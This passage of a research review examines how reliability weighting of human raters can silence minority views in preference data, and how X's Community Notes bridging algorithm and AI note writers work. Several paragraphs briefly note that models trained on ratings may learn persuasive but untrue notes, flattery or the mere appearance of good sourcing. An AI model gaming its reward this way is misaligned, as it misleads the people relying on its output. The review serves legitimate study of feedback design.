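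People who did not contribute to the training data should then judge the finished models, and separate tests should measure factual accuracy, which doesn't depend on taste. The differences to be detected are small. If each model wins about 40% of its comparisons against the same reference model, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point improvement requires roughly 4,200 human comparisons per model. Each version would also need several training runs, since results vary by chance from one run to the next.

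The results would also have to be broken down by group. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report who the low-scoring raters were, or whether the new models suited some people better and others worse. In PRISM, models chosen by white Americans raised average satisfaction but scored worse with nonwhite people. An average win rate on AlpacaEval 2 would not reveal such a trade-off.

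## How reputation weighting can discount minority views

Reputation weighting could make a model worse for some of its users even if every rater is careful and honest. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers infer a rater's reliability from how often that rater agrees with others.
2. Where groups of raters want different things, the scoring method takes the larger group's view as the right answer.
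3. Members of the smaller group therefore look inaccurate.
4. Their low scores also reduce their influence on every other comparison, including those where their views aren't unusual.

### Seven raters against three

Suppose that seven of ten raters belong to one group and three to another. Each reports their own group's view correctly 95% of the time. The groups prefer the same response in 60% of comparisons and different ones in the other 40%. A method like Dawid and Skene's will settle on the majority's view of the contested comparisons, where a minority rater matches the inferred answer only by slipping:

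minority rater's estimated accuracy = 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%

Each majority rater scores 95%. The log-odds weights are then 2.94 for each of the seven majority raters and 0.36 for each of the three in the minority. The minority makes up 30% of the raters but has only 5% of the total weight.

| Comparisons on which the groups differ | Minority rater's estimated accuracy | Weight | Minority's share of total weight |
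|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 | 30% |
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 | 21% |
| 20% | 77% | 1.21 | 15% |
| 40% | 59% | 0.36 | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 41% | −0.36 | Votes count in reverse |

A minority that differs from the majority on one comparison in ten loses nearly a third of its influence, because log-odds weights fall steeply as estimated accuracy drops just below 95%. If the groups differ on more than half the comparisons, a minority vote for response A counts as evidence for B, even when both groups prefer A.

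The majority would win most contested comparisons in an unweighted vote too, but a reward model also learns from the margin. Without weights, the majority's choice gets 68% of the votes, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.75. With weights, it gets 90%, and the gap triples to 2.25.

The effect on uncontested subjects is harder to defend. If the three minority raters and three of the others choose A on a difficult coding question, and the remaining four choose B, A wins the unweighted vote by six to four. With the weights above, B wins by 11.8 to 9.9, although the record contains no evidence that the minority raters know less about code.

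Demographic groups probably differ on far fewer than 40% of ordinary comparisons, since demographic traits explain little of the variation in ratings. But a minority could also be people who like short answers or who want a chatbot to stay out of politics. Reputation weighting penalizes raters for unusual tastes, so it penalizes a demographic group to the extent that its members share those tastes.

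### Labels that change sides

RE-PO can produce a similar result by reversing labels. When its confidence in a label falls below one half, training gives more weight to the response the rater rejected than to the one the rater chose.

Take reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.59 from the example, and a model that has learned the true division of votes on contested comparisons, 68% to 32%. Its confidence in a minority rater's label is then only 0.40. Averaged over all ten raters, the corrected labels favor the majority's choice by 83% to 17%. As the model learns this new division, its confidence in the minority's labels falls again:

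| Model's probability for the majority's choice | Confidence in a minority rater's label | Majority's share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.40 | 83% |
| 83% | 0.23 | 90% |
| 90% | 0.14 | 93% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 99% |

If the reliabilities stay fixed, a model that fully fits the corrected labels ends at about 99%. In practice, training may stop well before that, but each step moves the model in the same direction, so a pool in which three people in ten disagree comes to look almost unanimous.

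### When a vote of six to four becomes a certainty

*Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) shows that Dawid and Skene's method can turn a divided vote into near-certainty about one answer. If ten raters are each 90% accurate and vote six to four, the method gives the leading answer a probability of 98.8%. That is correct if the question has one right answer, since a lead of two votes means odds of 81 to 1. But if the vote reflects a real difference of opinion, the correct summary is that 60% of the raters chose the leading answer.

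The researchers also simulated 1,000 raters judging 100 items, defining the true answer to each item as the share of people who hold a view. Dawid and Skene's method estimated this share with an average error of 0.41, compared with 0.02 for simply counting votes.

A method can allow for careless raters without assuming that each item has a single correct answer. Ueda and colleagues altered the model so that each item has a true division of opinion, which a rater's error rates then distort. This version, Soft D&S, had an error of only 0.016, which rose relatively little as the researchers added up to 1,000 simulated spammers who answered at random. It takes longer to run and needs many ratings per person, and it doesn't by itself correct a pool in which one group outnumbers another.

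### Dissenters and spammers

Careful raters can still disagree. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), people who rated doctors' conversations with patients agreed poorly with each other (alpha between 0.24 and 0.34), but each person tended to give similar scores to similar questions about the same text (internal consistency of 0.958 out of a maximum of 1). This is weak evidence of care at best, because someone who gives every question the same score also looks consistent.

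In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether scoring methods find spammers or dissenters. They needed datasets that still contained known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered qualified. In DICES-350, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 items, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other dataset, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their own experience of crowd work, and 40 were spammers. The datasets' creators had identified the spammers using several kinds of evidence, including attention checks.

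The researchers scored every rater with three methods and removed the lowest scorers, a few more each time. One method averaged a rater's kappa with each of the other raters. MACE estimates the probability that a rater gives the true answer instead of spamming. CrowdTruth combines a rater's agreement with other individual raters and with the overall result, and gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items.

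On DICES-350, kappa and MACE worked best when the researchers removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. In the survey of workers, no method ever classified people more accurately than assuming nobody was a spammer. Once the researchers removed more than about 5% of raters, every method moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth did this fastest, even though it allows for ambiguity.

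Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. The methods were better at catching simulated spammers who clicked at random. A rater who always gives the same answer can get a good agreement score if that answer is the popular one. In the example of ten raters, if the inferred answer is "harmless" for 70% of items, someone who clicks "harmless" without reading scores 70%, while an honest member of the minority scores 59%.

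These results support the claim that agreement scores penalize dissent, but they come from two small datasets, neither of which contains comparisons between responses. The experiment also removed raters instead of giving them less weight. The main analysis doesn't break the removed raters down by demographic group, so it can't show whether any group lost more members than another.

### Scores that do not depend on agreement

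Gold questions about facts avoid the problem. Both groups in the example would get 95% of them right, so the minority would keep its 30% of the weight. But whoever writes a gold question also decides which answer counts as correct. The writer's opinion matters little if the question is about the correct dose of a drug, but it becomes the standard if the question is whether a joke is offensive.

Taking gold questions from the raters' own votes doesn't fully solve this. Chen and colleagues' rule, which requires at least 90% agreement, protects large minorities better than small ones. When the minority is 30% of raters, only 68% of raters agree on contested pairs, so these pairs rarely qualify. When the minority is 5%, average agreement on the same pairs is 90.5%, so many would become gold questions that minority raters usually fail.

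A developer can check how much the choice of standard matters by scoring raters against more than one. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) compares how demographic groups respond to the severity of safety violations, using first expert raters and then the rest of the crowd as the reference. A group that scores well against the experts but badly against the crowd may simply disagree with the crowd.

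Scores based on self-consistency don't penalize dissent either, since both groups in the example would repeat about 90% of their choices. But these scores may not be neutral, because some majority verdicts on harm changed when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered raters by consistency.

### Finding a minority in the votes

Chhan and colleagues tested whether votes alone can reveal that a low-scoring rater belongs to a group with different goals. The statistical technique behind Crowd-PrefRL's weights can detect a "cartel", a small group trying to steer the result away from the truth. The researchers interpreted such a group instead as a minority with different goals.

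In one experiment, 11 of 15 simulated raters preferred a simulated hopping robot to move forward quickly, and the other 4 preferred it to jump high. After the robot trained briefly on the average of both goals, each rater judged 100 pairs of its attempts. A threshold near zero separated the two groups' weights.

In a larger test with 110 majority and 40 minority raters, a clustering program found two groups without the number being set in advance. Combining the votes within each group gave results that matched the majority's true preferences on all pairs and the minority's on about 99%.

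After four times as much training, the groups of raters became indistinguishable. The robot had learned to run and jump at once, so an attempt that was better by one standard was usually better by the other, and the raters usually agreed.

With language models, the same silence can occur because a minority never saw a response it wanted, and the votes don't show whether this happened or the minority was satisfied.

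The method requires every rater to judge every pair, and it can't distinguish a sincere minority from a cartel in the original sense. How a developer should balance the preferences of two groups, once found, also remains an open question. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) applies a related idea to human judgments of subjective text, clustering raters by their agreement instead of taking a majority vote.

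### Separate scores for topics and groups

The proposed remedies differ mainly in what a developer has to know about the raters:

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by topic | Comparisons sorted by topic | Fewer ratings behind each score |
| Scores within groups | Each rater's group | Sensitive data, and weak estimates for small groups |
| A model of each rater | Many ratings linked to each person or their traits | Careless habits may pass for opinions |
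| Jury learning | Raters' traits and a chosen mix of jurors | Sensitive data, and power for whoever chooses |
| "Surprisingly popular" rule | Raters' guesses about other raters | An extra question, and poor results on matters of taste |
| Cap on weights | Only the weights | Less benefit from the best raters |

Scoring raters by topic stops a disagreement about politics from lowering someone's weight on code, but it makes the problem worse within politics. If the contested comparisons in the example are exactly the political ones, a minority rater's estimated accuracy on politics is 5%. The corresponding weight is −2.94, so the rater's political votes count heavily toward the options they rejected. A developer who scores by topic would have to identify where the disagreement is about values and turn the weighting off there.

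Scoring raters only against members of their own group avoids this. In the example, everyone would score 95%. Ueda and colleagues call this data splitting. They estimate each group's answers separately, then weight the results by each group's share of the target population, much as poststratification does.

In simulated data with 200 raters in one group and 400 in the other, Soft D&S with data splitting was the most accurate method when there were 150 or more items. A group-weighted vote that ignored reliability did better with 100 items, and also when there were few raters. Estimating each rater's error rate takes a lot of data, and splitting the data leaves less for each estimate.

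For a more realistic test, the researchers used data from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car should save. After preparing the data, they found no difference between men's and women's votes on whether to save male or female characters, so they had to add one artificially. A developer could likewise put effort into collecting raters' gender and find that it doesn't affect the result.

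*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that raters' moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories do, but that data on those values is expensive to collect.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests correcting for this more directly in subjective tasks by assigning higher quality scores to raters from minority groups. This restores their influence, but the score no longer measures quality. A developer could instead give a group more weight openly, through a separate group weight, and keep the quality score for measuring carelessness.

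### Predicting each rater's judgment

A model can also learn to predict each rater's label without deciding who is right. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model with shared inner layers, which learn from everyone's labels, and a separate output for each rater, which learns how that person judges. The developer can then combine the predictions in any way, or use their spread as a sign of disagreement.

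Models with a separate output for each rater did as well as or better than models trained on majority labels across seven tasks in detecting hate speech and emotions. The hate-speech data came from only 18 raters, who had labelled about 4,800 posts each, whereas MultiPref has about 184 ratings per person. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) found that separate outputs work poorly for raters who contributed few labels, and that models trained on combined labels are less accurate for people who differ from the majority.

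Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, replaced rater identities with a written description of each rater. They asked whether a comment offends the people it targets, who may be a small part of the rater pool. One part of their system predicts which group a comment targets, and another predicts how raters in that group would score it from 0 to 4. The average error in predicting the group's mean rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Identifying the target group was the weaker part of the system. In a check of 100 comments, it was exactly right 58% of the time and at least partly right 81% of the time.

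The descriptions drew on demographic traits and a short survey about online experiences, which together reduced the error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69. A version that used only race, social media use and whether the rater considers toxic posts a problem had an error of 0.79, the same as with all the demographic traits alone. So a developer can ask fewer intrusive questions, with some loss of accuracy.

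Removing names and account numbers doesn't make such data anonymous. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one rater, so a full set usually matched only one person. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that it may be unsafe for members of persecuted groups to identify themselves. They recommend using the predictions to decide where to collect more opinions from a community, not as a substitute for asking its members.

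Developers can also choose which raters to ask. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) describes a method that selects raters as well as items. On two of three datasets, it gave the best results for the raters the model served worst. The method requires a large pool of raters. On the third dataset, every method scored zero on one measure for the worst-served tenth of raters, because those people always disagreed with the predicted label.

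### Juries

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person deploying the model choose whose views count. That person might specify a jury of six women and six men, divided among several ethnic groups. The system draws raters who fit the description, predicts how each would judge a new comment and averages the predictions, weighting every juror equally regardless of their record. It repeats this process 100 times and reports the median result.

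The predictions come from a language model combined with a recommender system, like those used to suggest films. The combined model learns from each rater's own labels and, when there are few, also from the labels of similar raters. The researchers trained it on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The gain was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only raters' groups had an average error of 0.81, so much of the improvement came from using data on individuals.

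Eighteen online moderators then designed juries, 16 of which were usable. The share of nonwhite members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. Compared with the standard classifier, the juries changed an average of 13.6% of decisions on whether a comment was toxic, mostly for comments that had divided the original raters more than usual. The new prediction method may account for some of these changes. Running it with the original mix of raters would have isolated the effect of the juries.

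Coyne classifies jury learning under the authority model. But that model requires a random or representative group, and jury learning lets one person choose the jury's composition. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the system to exclude a relevant group, or that a platform could blame its own decisions on the jury. They recommend publishing each jury's composition.

Jury learning and models of individual raters also reproduce careless ratings. If a rater always clicks "harmless", the model will predict that they would click it again, so these methods still need gold questions or another check for spam.

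### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that can favor a minority without any record of its members' past work. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose seven of ten raters choose a response with dead links and expect 90% of people to do the same. The other three click the links and choose the honest response. They know that most people don't click, so they expect 80% to choose the response with dead links. On average, the raters predict that 87% will choose that response, but only 70% do. The honest response gets 30% of the votes, more than the predicted 13%, so it wins.

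The rule works here because the three know both the answer and the common mistake. But the same numbers could come from seven people who like long answers and three who like short ones. The short answer would win because people had underestimated how many others prefer it, even though neither preference is a mistake. The rule therefore suits questions with a right answer. It also needs several raters per comparison and two responses from each.

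### Limits on how much a rater can count

Capping the weights is the simplest remedy and requires no personal data. If no rater can count for more than twice as much as any other, the minority's share of the weight in the example of seven and three rises from 5% to 18%. That is still below its 30% share of the raters, but no vote counts against the answer it was cast for.

The cap also reduces the benefit of weighting when raters differ in accuracy. In the earlier example of one rater with 90% accuracy and two with 60%, the two weaker raters together could tie with the stronger one. If a coin settles the ties, the group is right 85% of the time, compared with 90% under full weights and 79% under equal votes. A floor of zero on the weights would be a milder limit, preventing reversed votes but leaving the minority with its 5%.

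Limits on individual raters don't restrain a group that votes alike. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019), which weights raters by how close their answers are to everyone else's, acknowledges that people who submit similar labels can raise their own weights. Scoring raters within groups doesn't help either, because the members of a coordinated group agree perfectly with each other. Community Notes, a system for adding context to social media posts, instead rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

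## Rewarding agreement between opposed groups: Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, attach short corrections or explanations to other people's posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note appears publicly once enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. The program began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. By March 2026 its enrollment records covered 1.4 million participants, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. X publishes the ratings and the algorithm it uses to select notes, so outsiders can see how a contributor's record affects their influence.

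### The bridging formula

The algorithm counts the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, then looks for the numbers that best predict every rating:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept measures how generous someone is across all notes, and the two factors describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The predicted rating goes up if these factors have the same sign and down if they have opposite signs. The algorithm isn't told who is on which side, but gives similar factors to people who tend to agree and opposite ones to people who tend to disagree. Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that in practice the factors follow politics closely, with negative values for left-leaning raters. The note intercept, which serves as the note's score, captures the support that generosity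 and viewpoint can't explain.

To appear publicly, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must meet some smaller conditions. Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings* that a penalty pulls these numbers toward zero and is five times as strong for intercepts as for factors. The formula therefore tends to attribute a note's support to viewpoint when viewpoint could explain it.

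Suppose two notes each have 100 ratings, 70 of them "helpful" and 30 "not helpful". Left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters a factor of +1. The overall mean and the rater intercept add up to 0.2 for every rater.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 35 of 50 (70%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 35 of 50 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
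| All raters who found it helpful | 70% | 70% |
| Note factor, without the penalty | 0 | −0.25 |
| Note intercept, without the penalty | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Note intercept, with the penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 |

For Note B, the formula predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.80 from the left and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.30 from the right, which matches the votes. Note A passes the threshold and Note B doesn't. If another 400 left-leaning raters judged Note B and 80% liked it, its average would rise to 78%, but its score would rise only from 0.31 to 0.32.

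The formula is less strict than its reputation suggests. In this example, the unpenalized score is the average of the shares of left- and right-leaning raters who found the note helpful, minus 0.2. With 50 raters on each side, a note that everyone on the left and 40% of the right found helpful would score the same as Note A. But one side can't publish a note alone, because even with unanimous support on the left, at least 20% of right-leaning raters have to find it helpful.

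The penalty also makes it harder for notes with few ratings to score highly. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. With the same mix of support, Note A would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

### How contributors gain and lose influence

New contributors have to rate notes before they can write them. Under rules that Twitter announced in 2022, they start with a Rating Impact score of zero, raise it by correctly identifying which notes will end up Helpful or Not Helpful, and can write notes once it reaches five. Repeatedly writing notes that end up Not Helpful lowers the score and can temporarily lock a contributor out of writing.

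A separate score decides whether a person's ratings count. X's *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives this formula:

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings a person has made, and s is how many of them matched the note's final verdict. A rating is valid if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a verdict, so nobody can build a record by copying known outcomes. The penalty h counts the notes that the person called helpful although other raters strongly agreed that the notes were harassing or abusive. Someone who matched the verdict on 15 of 20 valid ratings scores 0.75. Calling a single abusive note helpful would cut that to 0.25.

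The algorithm fits the bridging formula to everyone's ratings, then drops raters who score below 0.66 and fits it again. It also drops people with fewer than ten ratings and people whose own notes did badly, for instance writers with fewer than five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one. A rater's record therefore determines only whether their ratings count, unlike the graded weights in earlier sections. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) criticize the model for giving all raters equal influence on a note's quality score once it has accounted for ideology. They argue that this slows consensus and leaves the score vulnerable to careless or strategic raters, and propose adding a quality parameter for each rater.

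Raters still earn their standing by agreeing with verdicts, but those verdicts need support from both sides instead of just a majority. In the earlier example of a group of seven raters and a group of three, majority-based scoring gave careful minority raters an accuracy of 59%. Suppose the two groups sit at opposite ends of the bridging formula's axis. A contested note that appeals to 95% of one group and 5% of the other has an unpenalized intercept of 0.30, too low for a Helpful verdict. If such notes stay undecided, they don't count toward anyone's record, and raters in both groups match about 95% of the remaining verdicts.

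### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training language models on these ratings. Three of the paper's authors work on Community Notes at X. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), and it has three steps:

1. Train a reward model to predict how various types of rater would judge a new note.
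2. Combine the predictions to calculate the note intercept that those ratings would produce.
3. Train a language model to write notes with a high predicted intercept.

An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices, whereas RLCF keeps the predicted opinions separate until the bridging formula combines them.

The main safeguard is that people still rate every note, and only their ratings decide which notes appear publicly. Li and colleagues also suggest rewarding notes that are new in style or approach, checking that each rating account belongs to a different person, and limiting the influence of any single account. To help raters look past good writing, one AI could argue against a note while another defends it.

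Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to win ratings may learn to write persuasive notes that aren't true, or may settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They also warn that human writers may lose interest and that volunteers may face more notes than they can rate. They present RLCF as a research program and report no experiment with it.

X has since trained a model on this kind of feedback. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes CN Grok, a version of the company's Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data. The training uses "inputs about what people previously found helpful", which leaves open whether the reward is a predicted intercept, as it is in RLCF. CN Grok is part of X's Community Writer, which picks posts, drafts notes, filters the drafts and deletes notes that are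 doing badly. One of the filters is another customized Grok model, trained to predict whether a note will be rated Helpful.

AI writers have reputations too. X calculates a hit rate from each one's recent notes:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

Undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings don't count toward a writer's hit rate. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. A higher hit rate affects only how many notes a writer can submit, and raters apply the same standard to each note.

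Other developers can't simply copy the approach for a general chatbot, because X forbids using its content to train foundation or frontier models.

### AI-written notes in 2026

The two independent evaluations with the most data seem to contradict each other:

| | Share of AI notes shown publicly | Share of human notes shown publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
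| R Street Institute, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI was at a disadvantage because it could write only about posts that enough users had already flagged. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. AI notes also received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes), and the formula penalizes notes with few ratings.

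R Street compared all 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts with human notes across the platform. Among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated Helpful. However, the human notes mostly concern other posts. AI accounts choose from posts that users have already questioned, so some of their advantage may come from working on easier posts.

To get around the difference in timing, Li and Bakker analyzed 108,169 individual ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored 0.098 higher than human notes among politically neutral raters, 0.095 higher among left-leaning raters, and only 0.012 higher among right-leaning raters. In the paper's main statistical model, this advantage disappears at a rater factor of about 0.55 and becomes a disadvantage further to the right. That weakens the paper's conclusion that AI notes do better across the political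 spectrum.

Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The share of notes that would have appeared publicly was 2.4% for AI and 1.9% for humans, a difference that could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings matched 71% of the time.

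Raters' most distinctive complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. Raters chose this reason in 36.6% of their less favorable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. The AI often corrected jokes and opinions as though they were factual claims.

Miller and colleagues evaluated the Community Writer over four weeks in June 2026. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated Helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. Of the posts that had a Helpful note, 42% had no human-written note. These are X's figures for its own system, and they cover the whole process, including the filters and the deletions, so they don't show how much the training of CN Grok contributed. Li and Bakker's writer used GPT-5-mini with careful prompts and was not itself trained on community ratings, though it used one of X's quality filters. A model can therefore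 write well-received notes without RLCF.

Feedback can also improve a single note instead of a model. In X's collaborative notes, which began in February 2026, Grok drafts a note and revises it after contributors rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and seldom adopted subjective judgments about policy. Revision generally made the notes more helpful, but they still reached Helpful status less often than notes written by humans alone or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

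Indicator argues in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026) that a system meant to empower users now depends on a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, whose bots have their own biases in topic and language. Miller and colleagues reply that human raters keep the final say. That protects readers from notes that raters reject, but it doesn't fill gaps in coverage, because raters can only approve notes that a bot or person has written.

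### Disagreement off the main axis

The formula gives each rater one factor, so it can represent only one line of disagreement. A minority at one end of that line gains a lot of influence. In the example of Note B, 20 right-leaning raters mattered as much as 80 left-leaning ones. The formula gives no extra influence to a minority whose members are spread evenly along the line.

Suppose the minority, three raters in ten, are religious people who are equally common on the left and right. A contested note that the larger group likes then gets 68% support on each side, which gives it an unpenalized intercept of 0.48 and a Helpful verdict. If every contested note's verdict matched the majority's view, the minority raters would match only 59% of verdicts. This is below the cutoff of 0.66, so their ratings would all be dropped in the second round, whereas log-odds weights left them with 5% of the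 total weight.

X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a partial solution, which is to use separate versions of the formula for different regions and certain topics, so that raters can line up differently in each. The topic versions also skip the filter on raters, because it removes too many ratings from a small dataset. A minority whose views don't fit the axis would keep its ratings in those versions, but each version still has only one axis. A formula with more factors could represent more kinds of disagreement, but it would need ratings from more kinds of people on each note, and most notes already get too few ratings.

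### Notes that never get a verdict

In R Street's data, 79.5% of human notes and 71.5% of AI notes still needed more ratings. Many had too few raters, while others had plenty of support but nearly all of it from one side. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings effectively required for a Helpful verdict.

Some caution is deliberate, since a note shown after only a few early ratings may turn out to be wrong. But Laprevotte estimates that the penalty for having few ratings blocks many good notes. Of 529,847 undecided notes that met every other main condition, about a third would have passed if they had received more ratings of the same quality. Many will never receive them, since 69% of the older notes in this group got no further ratings from established contributors after their third day.

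Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 past notes, this rule recovered 75% of X's Helpful verdicts and added 35,945 notes. Contributors whom X had sampled to rate notes found the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published. According to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), complaints about speed led X to announce a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025.

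Missing verdicts matter most for training a language model on divisive subjects, where bridging support is hardest to find. A model trained only on verdicts would learn little about these subjects. RLCF's reward model could avoid this by learning from individual ratings, which exist even for undecided notes. But it would then have to predict low rewards for most notes on these subjects, and the language model might learn to say as little as possible.

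### Coordinated raters

Bridging makes it hard for one side to promote a note but fairly easy to block one. If 15 additional right-leaning raters coordinate to mark Note A as not helpful, its score falls from 0.46 to 0.39 and it no longer qualifies, even though they are only 13% of its 115 raters.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the algorithm with simulated raters and found that it suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes. According to Laprevotte's summary of the paper, a coordinated group making up 5–20% of raters can suppress the notes it targets.

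People have tried to coordinate ratings on the real system. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to mark a note on one of its own X posts as not helpful. The post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine, and the note refuted it. The note reached Helpful status and later lost it, but ratings from people who never saw the request could also explain the change.

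X delays every qualifying note by at least 30 minutes, and by up to three hours if a statistical model predicts that the note will lose its Helpful status. X says one of the model's signals is whether ratings arrive in bursts. The delay makes it harder to get a bad note shown quickly, but it doesn't protect a good note from organized opposition. The filter on rater helpfulness helps only if the attackers have poor records on other notes, and accounts can build good records before they attack.

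### Agreement across groups and accuracy

The bridging formula removes only errors that vary along its axis of disagreement, so it does not correct mistakes that both sides share. If raters on the left and right all neglect to click on links, a note with dead links can still earn a high intercept.

The evidence on accuracy is good but narrow. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, in which 97% of the notes were entirely accurate. But vaccines have plenty of authoritative sources, and those notes were written before AI writers joined. X also has a safeguard that resembles the "surprisingly popular" rule. If more raters mark a note as incorrect than the model predicted, the note has to meet a higher threshold.

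Li and Bakker's results give some reason to worry about training on helpfulness. Raters were more likely to praise AI notes for good sources and less likely to call them biased. But in their less favorable ratings, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%, a difference that could be chance). Better sources may well make notes more accurate, and the sites the AI cited had better records for factual reporting. A reward based on ratings would still favor the appearance of good sourcing wherever raters don't check. It would also favor flattery that people on both sides enjoy, just as OpenAI's users helped to reward flattery in GPT-4o.

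## How raters respond to being scored

When a score decides whether people get work or how much their opinions count, they have a reason to rate differently. Some will take more care, but others may pick easier tasks, exaggerate, copy a chatbot or open a new account. The scoring methods in earlier sections don't account for these changes, because they treat accuracy as a fixed trait that a developer can estimate from past ratings.

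### Approval rates on crowd platforms

The approval rate on Mechanical Turk, the share of a worker's past tasks that buyers accepted, was once a good guide to quality. In an experiment with 694 American workers in the early 2010s, 2.6% of those with approval rates above 95% failed an attention check, compared with 33.9% of those with lower rates. One check asked workers whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television, and 16.4% of the lower-rated workers said yes. The higher-rated workers also answered personality questionnaires more consistently. Adding attention checks didn't improve the higher-rated workers' data, so the approval rate alone seemed to be enough.

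A follow-up recruited 537 workers with rates of at least 95% in less than two days, but found only about 30 with rates below 90% in ten days, even at higher pay. Perhaps the bad workers had left, or hardly anyone had a low score anymore.

Later comparisons favor the second explanation. When researchers compared workers whom a vetting service had approved with those it had blocked, the blocked workers did no better than chance on several measures. An ordinary Mechanical Turk sample generally fell between the two groups, and the researchers concluded that approval rates no longer controlled quality. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave workers on three platforms 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", and concluded that Mechanical Turk data should not be trusted.

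Platforms paid for several of the studies that compare them, so the results should be read with some caution. OConnel and colleagues (2025) note that Prolific funded two studies that favored Prolific, while CloudResearch, which recruits through Mechanical Turk, sponsored one with the opposite result. Mechanical Turk is closing, according to Prolific's *MTurk's closure marks the end of an era*, but the problem with its scores could arise on any platform where buyers grade workers.

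### Why almost everyone has a high score

*Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2016) reports that approval rates on Mechanical Turk were often above 97% regardless of the quality of the work. Many buyers accept everything because a buyer who rejects bad work has to deal with complaints, while the warning mostly benefits other buyers. *A panel for lemons* (2019), which draws on five studies of 1,875 Mechanical Turk workers, examines how this positivity bias makes reputations less informative.

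Gaikwad and colleagues designed a system, also called Boomerang, in which the ratings people give affect whom they work with later. Workers whom a buyer rates highly get early access to that buyer's next tasks, so a buyer who overrates a careless worker will probably get more careless work. Likewise, a worker who rates a buyer highly sees that buyer's tasks at the top of the list.

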